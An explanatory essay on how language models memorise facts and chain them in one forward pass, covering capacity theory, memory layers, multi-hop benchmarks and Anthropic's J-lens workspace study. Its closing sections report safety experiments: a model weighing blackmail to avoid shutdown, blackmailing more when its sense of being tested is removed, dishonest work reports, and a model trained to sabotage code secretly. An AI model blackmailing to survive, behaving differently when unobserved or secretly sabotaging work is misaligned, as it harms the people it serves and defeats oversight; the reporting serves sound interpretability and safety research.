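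This requirement applies to the whole model, though. If a transformer needs more weights for more facts, it must be memorizing them, but it could store them in its feed-forward layers, attention layers or embeddings (the vectors the network assigns to tokens before the first layer).

### Many facts in one matrix

Nichani and colleagues began with a memory that consists of a single matrix, the same kind of memory that ROME's derivation assumes. Each subject has a random vector e of length 1 and d dimensions, and each answer has a similar vector u. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

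W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

To look up the first subject, multiply W by its vector:

W e₁ = u₁ + (e₂ · e₁) u₂ + (e₃ · e₁) u₃ + …

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference from the other facts. If all the subject vectors were at right angles, the interference would vanish, but d dimensions have room for only d such vectors. Random vectors overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√d. Recall can still work because the right answer only has to score higher than every other answer. The right answer scores about 1, while interference adds roughly √N/d to the score of a wrong answer, so the number of facts N can approach d², apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit rises from 1,000 facts to something approaching a million. This result assumes that no two subjects share an answer. If they do, the limit for this kind of memory can fall to about d.

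A feed-forward layer with m hidden neurons can store about m × d facts, apart from logarithmic factors. In this design, the nonlinearity roughly raises every overlap to a power. Cubing, for example, turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves 1 unchanged, which reduces the interference without weakening the right answer.

The team then put these memories into a one-layer transformer. Its task was to find one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. They proved that two designs work. In one, attention finds the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer. The other has no feed-forward layer. Attention raises the scores of all answers associated with the subject and all answers associated with the relation, and only the right answer is in both groups. This is much like the additive mechanism other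 researchers found in Pythia.

In trained models of this kind, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights, and extra attention weights could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect facts in feed-forward layers in particular, which fits the later finding that Qwen models rely more on attention for recall.

They also found that a simplified model learned to use the relation before it learned to use the subject. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name some country's capital more or less at random. It had learned that the answer should be a capital, whatever the country, but it still had to memorize each country's capital separately.

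### Layers designed to store facts

The guarantee for feed-forward layers matches the information-theoretic limit only up to logarithmic factors, and these can be large. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, put the gap at a factor of about (log F)¹¹ for F facts, which is over a trillion for a million facts, ignoring constants. The design does far better in practice than its guarantee, but we can infer very little about a real model from a bound this loose.

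Dugan and colleagues designed a layer in two parts, an encoder that maps each subject to a short code and a decoder that expands the code into the answer's vector. It needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the earlier design, and for some sets of vectors it matched the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. It also works for nearly any arrangement of input and output vectors, whereas the earlier proof assumed that they were spread evenly in all directions, which isn't true in real models.

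Garcia and colleagues examined what a transformer needs in order to use such a layer. They measured the right answer's lead over its closest competitor, which in the simplest case is at least

1 − constant × √(F log F / (m d))

The lead shrinks as the number of facts grows, but adding neurons to the layer restores it. Any lead above zero is enough when the input is exact, but attention also passes on traces of other words. In the experiments, layers that gave the correct output for every clean query still failed inside a transformer until the lead was large enough to outweigh this noise. The design's capacity is proportional to W / log W, where W is the number of weights, and this matches the information-theoretic limit.

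Both teams also replaced the entire feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts. In Dugan and colleagues' experiment, the model gave the new answers, and its prediction loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts and scored nearly perfectly on making the intended changes without side effects, while existing editing methods fell as low as about 30%. The feed-forward layer holds the facts in these models, but only because the researchers designed it to. Nobody has shown that GPT-2's layers are separate modules in this sense.

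*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models use examples in a prompt, constructs an even more literal table. Its feed-forward layer has three hidden neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require three million neurons. Given a subject and a relation, the right answer gets a score of 4 and every other answer gets 2. By contrast, the layer that computes a maximum uses the same three neurons for every pair of numbers.

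The team kept the table fixed and trained only the attention. The prompt gave two subjects with their answers, such as two people and their birthplaces, and then a third subject. The model had to output the relation, then the third subject's answer. Eight training examples were often enough for high accuracy. Even a transformer whose feed-forward layer is a literal lookup table can thus use the table more than once to work out something the prompt doesn't state.

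### Facts stored in the embeddings

All of these designs fix the subject's vector in advance, usually at random, so the other weights have to store the facts. A real model learns its embeddings along with its other weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows that when embeddings are learned, the feed-forward layer can have a completely different function.

In this design, each subject's embedding contains a separate block for every relation, and each block holds a code for the answer. Marie Curie's embedding might have one block for Warsaw and another for physicist. The feed-forward layer only has to pass on the block that the question asks about. A simplified version needs one neuron for each digit of the code:

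output = f(digit + gate − 1)

The digit is 0 or 1. If the question is about that block's relation, the gate is 1 and the digit passes through unchanged. Otherwise the gate is 0 and so is the output. The same neurons work for every person, so adding a person requires a new embedding and at most a slightly larger layer. For N subjects and R relations, the embedding needs 6R log N + 1 dimensions, and the width of the feed-forward layer also grows only with R log N.

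The researchers then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether they would learn this solution. With 16 relations, models with learned embeddings memorized every fact once the embeddings had 128 dimensions, while models with fixed random embeddings needed 512. A simple linear formula could read each answer from a subject's learned embedding, but it did no better than chance with the random embeddings, as one would expect.

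The design still has to store the facts, but it stores them in the embeddings instead of the feed-forward layer. With 128 dimensions, the embedding table has about 524,000 numbers for 65,536 facts, or eight per fact, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier designs.

One experiment tested the second sign of a memory. The researchers froze a trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen feed-forward layer then answered many questions about the new facts correctly. It should have failed if it had memorized the old facts. Instead, it had learned a way to select answers that also worked for new facts. But the researchers had to supply those facts through the embeddings, so the model as a whole was still recalling stored answers.

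Models with too few dimensions also made different mistakes depending on where the facts were stored. With learned embeddings of 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, like giving "physicist" as Curie's birthplace. In a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. Researchers might be able to use this difference to distinguish the two mechanisms in larger models, though nobody has tried it yet.

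### How far this applies to GPT-2

GPT-2 has no embedding for the Space Needle, only for tokens such as "Need" and "le", so the geometric design can't apply unchanged. The vector at "le" could still serve as the subject's embedding once the early layers have added information to it. Some early layers would then work as a memory, and later layers would select from that information.

The linear probes described earlier, from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, gave results compatible with this in Qwen, Llama and Phi models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probes' score for facts about people rose from 0.44 before the first layer to 0.69 at the best one. The best layers were usually between half and four fifths of the way through the network. On facts from T-REx that the models knew, the probe put the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always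 giving the most common answer. However, the researchers tested the selection mechanism by intervention only in their small models.

The small models also store random facts, which lack the patterns that help make real facts easier to store. A person's native language, for instance, is a good guide to their country. Nichani and colleagues left open whether larger models use constructions like theirs, and theorists still disagree about how storage is divided between attention and feed-forward layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) again puts the memory in the feed-forward layers, with a few attention heads passing them enough information to identify a stored sequence.

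The capacity results show that a feed-forward layer could hold many facts, and the geometric results show that a model can memorize facts without using the layer to store them. GPT-2 may well memorize facts in both ways.

### Adding a lookup table on purpose

Some researchers have built explicit lookup tables into language models, mostly to make the models more efficient. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such designs, including PlugLM, which replaces some feed-forward layers with a memory that can be updated without retraining the whole model. If ordinary feed-forward layers were already efficient lookup tables, replacing them with explicit ones shouldn't change much.

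Searching a table of millions of keys one at a time would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by splitting each key in half. With 1,024 options for each half, there are 1,048,576 complete keys, but the model compares its query with only 2,048 halves to find the best matches. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory did better than an ordinary 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

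*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) used this method to replace three feed-forward layers in models from Meta with memory layers that share one table of entries. Unlike an ordinary feed-forward layer, a memory layer uses only the few entries that best match its input. In the results table below, the first two tests are mostly about single facts, HotpotQA requires combining facts, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

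| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.3 billion parameters | 7.8 | 32.6 | 13.9 | 72.7 |
| With 1 million entries | 13.7 | 42.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| With 64 million entries | 20.8 | 62.1 | 20.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 25.1 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.4 |

The tables helped most with single facts. On TriviaQA, the small model with the largest table nearly matched Llama 2, which had used ten times as much computation in training. Part of the improvement comes from the extra parameters, since 64 million entries add well over 100 billion. But a model with its extra parameters in additional feed-forward networks scored only 8.1 on Natural Questions, though its total size was about the same as that of the model with a million-entry table.

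Replacing three feed-forward layers with memory layers worked better than replacing one, but with six, the overall prediction loss was back to where it was with one. The additional feed-forward layers must have been doing something useful that the table couldn't.

*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) went further and turned every feed-forward layer into a table. Each layer received only the current token's original embedding, without the surrounding text, so it would add the same vector at "le" in "Space Needle" as at any other "le". At 737 million parameters, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 19.7 to 22.1. A larger model nearly matched the ordinary design when three eighths of its feed-forward weights could use context. Much of a feed-forward layer's value therefore seems to come from responding to context, whether to find a stored fact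 or to calculate something.

The team also halved the tables' contribution in a trained model and found that scores fell more on tests of recall than on tests of reasoning. Accuracy fell from 51.6% to 31.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but only from 52.3% to 50.1% on Winogrande, a reasoning test. This is weak evidence that reasoning depends less on the tables, because Winogrande questions have two choices and the model was already close to chance before the change.

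A different table helped with reasoning as well as facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module built at DeepSeek and Peking University that uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a fixed table. A gate reduces an entry's influence if it doesn't fit the context. Of two models with 27 billion parameters and the same amount of computation per token, the one with Engram scored 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

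Cheng and colleagues explain this with an example from earlier research. At the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", a model's internal state first represents the country, then the title, and only by layer 6 the person. A model with a table can look up the phrase immediately, leaving more layers for other work. Consistent with this, the Engram model's internal states at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers "simulate retrieval through computation".

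When the team switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had evidently come to rely on the table for facts, although switching off part of a trained model can also disrupt the rest. With the total number of parameters fixed, the model did best when the table had about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Larger shares made the model worse, so the table could not replace the other layers.

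These experiments are only indirect evidence about GPT-2, because a model trained with a table may organize its other layers differently from an ordinary model. They do suggest that ordinary layers use part of their capacity to recognize names and stock phrases, which a table can do with less computation, and part for context-dependent work that these tables couldn't do.

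## Combining facts before answering

If a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by recalling first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, it chains two lookups, a simple case of multi-step inference. The recall experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J couldn't have revealed such a chain, because each prompt could be answered from a single stored fact.

Researchers test for such chains with two-hop questions that the model has to answer immediately. If the model could first write an intermediate answer, such as "Texas", it could read the word back on the next forward pass, and the test would show little about what one pass can do. Models often fail two-hop questions after one of the facts is edited, but edited facts differ too much from learned ones for these failures to show whether a model can combine learned facts in one pass.

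### Second hops that start too late

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop is identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second is recalling his mother. The team tested the first hop by checking whether the description of the singer moved the model's internal state toward Stevie Wonder. They tested the second by checking whether strengthening that state brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named him. They found strong evidence for the first hop, which grew with model size, but only moderate evidence for the second, which did not. For certain kinds of question, though, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both hops.

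Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. A model identifies the singer in its early layers, and only then can it look up his mother. If the layers that hold this fact have already run, the model can't combine the two facts, even though it contains both. The team tested this by taking an internal state from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier one in a second run, which gave the model another chance to use those layers. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one of these insertions produced the right answer. The team tried many combinations of layers, so some of these successes may be luck. But the explanation fits the later ROME experiments in which an edit to the second fact worked better in later layers.

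Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts that never appeared in the same document. The models could state each fact and could combine two of them in a written chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance when both facts were invented, but did better when one came from their original training. So the models of 2023 and 2024 could chain two lookups in one pass, but not reliably.

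### Three hops without writing anything down

Newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested them on facts they had learned in ordinary training. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall 86 and then radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Pushkin died. The model has to recall 37, then Nebraska, then goldenrod.

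Few documents probably mention Tesla's age and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct association between them. Greenblatt also chose question types for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He left out questions such as the birthday of the 17th US president, because a model may treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson and so need to recall only one fact. The Dallas question has a similar weakness.

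GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. The table shows the percentages for two models from 2025, with and without filler (counting from 1 to 300 after the question).

| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. If each hop succeeded independently with the same probability, a score of 60% on two hops would imply about 77% per hop, 46% on three hops and 36% on four. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than that on three hops and far worse on four. The calculation is rough because the questions differ in more than length, but it suggests that accumulated errors on individual hops don't fully explain why long chains fail. The obvious candidate for the other cause is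 that the model runs out of layers before it completes the chain.

The filler gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel. It contains no intermediate results, and it can't lengthen the longest chain of computation, because within a pass information only moves up through the layers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can recall two separate facts and add them fairly easily, but they struggle to use the result for one more lookup. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would go on struggling with questions such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Both models got this one right in all 128 attempts. The sum is 168, which they probably calculated rather than recalled. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the question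 asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

Greenblatt also put the facts into the prompt as tables, so that Opus 4.5 only had to match strings at each hop. With the question and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The main difficulty is apparently getting facts out of the weights in the right order, not chaining lookups.

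Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt began the answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. This unnatural setup may have lowered Gemini's scores. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would have raised them. All the models tested have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

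Correct answers to these questions are evidence that the model chained lookups and, for the sums, did some arithmetic on the facts it recalled. Each question has one correct path, so a model can answer it without considering alternatives.

### From Texas to California

Correct answers don't show how a model reached them. Researchers at Anthropic studied the internal workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They replaced its feed-forward layers with an imitation that was easier to interpret, related to the transcoders described earlier, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

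For the Dallas question, the researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use the shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. In the real model, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A model that relied only on the association between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital. This is good evidence that the model chained two lookups, although each was still of the ordinary kind.

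The team also gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

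This is planning in a modest sense, because the model selects a word several tokens ahead and then selects earlier words to fit it. Two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", were present together, and removing one led the model to use the other sensibly. A single lookup can't easily explain that. But the experiment doesn't show the model comparing the two words to determine which is better, and the plan lasts for only one line.

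"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" acknowledges that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are among the successes, and even there the readable imitation of the model captures only part of the mechanism. The examples therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can do these things, but not how often it does.

### Words a model is ready to say

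In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published a much larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the main results on two other Claude models.

Earlier researchers often read a middle layer by treating its vector as if it had already left the last layer, as Geva and colleagues did for "Iron Man". This method, the logit lens, fails when the layers represent information differently. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for the difference with derivatives, much as earlier researchers had done to find the linear map from Miles Davis to "trumpet". For each layer they calculated

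J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the vector at one position in that layer, and h_final is the vector near the end of the network at the same position or a later one. The derivatives measure how a small push to h changes what comes out. The team averaged them over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text, so that J keeps the effects that recur across contexts. To read a state, they computed

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

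where norm rescales the vector and W is the model's usual matrix for turning a final vector into vocabulary scores. They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It assigns every word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

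Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The team uses the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be built from a small number of them. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. That figure is a poor measure of importance, because *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction chosen by this kind of averaging can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation. The paper also shows that the lens favors directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts, so it is not very surprising that changing them changes the output.

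A readout alone also can't show that the model reasons with the words in the readout. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the lens as an approximate estimate of the outputs a model anticipates. "Spider" might appear because the model could soon mention spiders, while the model computes the answer elsewhere.

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel makes a broader version of this complaint in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the method starts from what a model can report, so finding that these states support reports is close to circular. He also points out that the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure. Hoel is disputing the suggestion that the results bear on consciousness, and his objection is strong on that point. It matters less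 for multi-step inference, where the test is whether changing an unspoken step changes the conclusion. Hoel allows that the reportable information may be useful for reasoning in several steps.

### Changing the unspoken step

To test this, the team exchanged one word's direction for another's. If a state has the coordinate a along the spider direction and b along the ant direction, the new state is

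new h = h + (a − b) · (ant − spider)

Swapping the spider component (a = 3) with the ant component (b = 0.5) adds 2.5 times the ant direction minus 2.5 times the spider direction to the model's state. The state then has a spider component of 0.5 and an ant component of 3, and is otherwise unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-hop prompts, with a random replacement from the same category each time, the model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

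A less interesting explanation is that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", so the exchange would supply the answer directly. Neel Nanda, who led the study of athletes at Google DeepMind, describes a related possibility in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of replies that Anthropic invited and published. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might activate a general idea of Frenchness and, in parallel, the idea of a capital city. Their sum could point to Paris without the model using France as an intermediate result.

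If either explanation were right, exchanging the answers should work at the same depth as exchanging the intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network. Nanda accepts this as good evidence against both explanations in Claude's case. But when he and two colleagues repeated the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate, so the Qwen result doesn't show a chain. He suspects this happened because their questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

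The team also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's state. For 90 two-hop prompts, they used a separate method to find a vector for each intermediate concept, averaging the model's states over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space, usually 10% to 15% of its variation, and the remainder, then swapped each part separately.

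| What the team exchanged | Answers that followed the exchange |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the averaged vector inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The small part produced most of the effect, and the large part acted mainly through it. This is the study's strongest result on inference, because it starts with a vector found without the J-lens.

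Arithmetic shows the sequence of steps most clearly. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled from 0 to 100), then 49 in the final layers. Moving states between runs showed that the same depths mattered for the answer. The model may have memorized the sums for each step, but the order shows that it used one result to get the next. Nanda couldn't reproduce the arithmetic or poetry results on Qwen, and he thinks his team's errors or a weaker model could explain this.

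To study planning, the team repeated the rhyme experiment with a new method. Sonnet 4.5 read "The soldier marched into the night," and continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the team replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", as one would expect if the model was planning the rhyme and not just predicting it.

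One representation can also serve several lookups. After the team replaced France with China, Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. ROME's edits, by contrast, often failed to spread. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the team doubled the edit's strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the directions for single words don't capture.

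### What survives without the J-space

If the J-space carries intermediate results, removing it should impair multi-step inference but not simpler tasks. At each position in a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's components along the ten strongest J-lens directions. They left in place the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer.

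Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the team removed the directions over the widest band of layers. Most of its next-word predictions on ordinary text changed far less. The model still wrote fluently but lost track of things it had inferred from context, such as a botanist's nationality, which it had inferred from the name of a plant species.

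The team then tested the model on 14 tasks. It kept all or nearly all of its score on judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out, picking answers out of a passage, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. It scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, a simple cipher and TriviaQA. Its math scores fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

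TriviaQA doesn't fit the simplest account of these results. Anthropic's summary says Claude can recall simple facts without the J-space, but TriviaQA tests factual recall with quiz questions. MMLU supports the claim, although it shows the model the possible answers. Some quiz questions require several steps because they describe a person or place instead of naming it. Still, the results suggest that without the J-space, Claude keeps more of its ability to recognize facts than to produce them. The France experiment also changed answers that needed only one lookup, so simple recall can draw on the J-space even if it doesn't always depend on it.

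A more controlled experiment had Sonnet 4.5 use the same information for different tasks. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. When asked what language the passage was in, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish and detected a French sentence among the Spanish ones. The pattern held across eight passages.

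Line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues a text with fixed line widths has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the forties to sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked which letter the number starts with, its answer changed from F to S.

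These experiments show that a well-practiced process can use information directly, or the model can make the same information available for whatever the question requires. Lookup and inference are compatible on this account. Nanda still describes the recall of facts about Michael Jordan as essentially a database lookup in the feed-forward layers. Later steps can then use the results, including "basketball" and "Chicago".

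### One workspace or many

Gurnee and colleagues named their result after global workspace theory. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialized processes at once, most of them unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark. They see parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its wide influence, and the division between flexible and automatic tasks.

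They also list differences. The brain's workspace depends on loops to keep a thought active, and a forward pass has none, although successive layers and the text the model has written may partly serve the same purpose. The theory further predicts that a representation enters the workspace suddenly and completely. Their first draft called for a test of this, and the team added one in which they gave the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other.

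Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness separate three claims: that some representations are widely available for reasoning and report, that these representations form one connected stream, and that the stream is a workspace like the one in the theory. They consider the first claim well supported and the other two unproven. Representations that help with arithmetic and those that help with poetry might both show up in the lens even if they are largely unrelated.

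Evidence from other models is mixed. Hoel's essay reproduces an analysis of open models that doesn't show the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. He cautions that the analysis is early and not an exact replication. Nanda found a similar but less clean division in Qwen, with four or five overlapping bands of layers.

Whether there is one workspace or several hardly matters for two-hop questions, since the result of the first step only has to reach the second. It matters more for deliberation, because comparing options requires bringing them together somewhere. The J-space has limited room for this. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. The model could hold two concepts at once when told to, but had trouble when one of the tasks was multi-step arithmetic.

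### Choosing between answers

According to Anthropic's summary, the findings make it possible to distinguish decisions Claude made deliberately from automatic ones. "Deliberately" means roughly that the decision went through the J-space. Answering the spider question also goes through the J-space, though it involves no weighing of options.

Two other experiments come closer to deliberation. In one, the model read a record of past choices between A and B and a statement that the latest choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The prompt included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, the lens showed mainly the suitable one, such as "repeat" after a happy outcome. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice in both directions, so the model had selected a strategy before it selected a letter. But the rule is simple enough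 to follow without comparing the likely outcomes of A and B.

Dehaene and Naccache describe the other experiment, which grew out of their suggestions. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer France when it was supposed to name a different country. So the model represents the leading candidate partly in order to reject it, which is one part of deliberation, although here the instruction supplied the reason for rejecting France.

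In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the team removed the directions for words about the scenario being a test, the model attempted blackmail in 13.

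Dehaene and Naccache take readouts of this kind as clear signs of a hidden space for deliberation. That seems too strong. Words such as "leverage" show that the model recognized what the emails could be used for, as a good reader of the story would, but not that it compared blackmail with the alternatives. Nanda adds a problem with the intervention. Removing "fake" and similar words makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. It wrote this in 3% of runs after the intervention, down from 71%. Comparison of options is easier to find in the written reasoning, which extends over many forward passes. There, in most of the altered runs, the model still rejected blackmail because it was wrong.

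A training experiment gives better evidence that such words affect choices. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to explain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but never trained it on how to behave in the task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" had become more active in the J-space, and removing 176 directions for words of this kind raised the score to 0.22. The same removal had no effect on the model without this training. A consideration the model never wrote down apparently influenced its reports.

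None of this by itself shows a lasting goal. Each forward pass builds its J-space afresh from the text and the weights, and as Dehaene and Naccache point out, a conversation leaves the weights unchanged. Anything that lasts must therefore be in the text or the weights. The study's closest example of a lasting goal is a model that researchers deliberately trained to write sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. This is a stable disposition that came from the weights. But the experiment didn't test whether the model would find another way to sabotage code if its usual one were blocked, so the results can't distinguish a goal from a well-trained habit.
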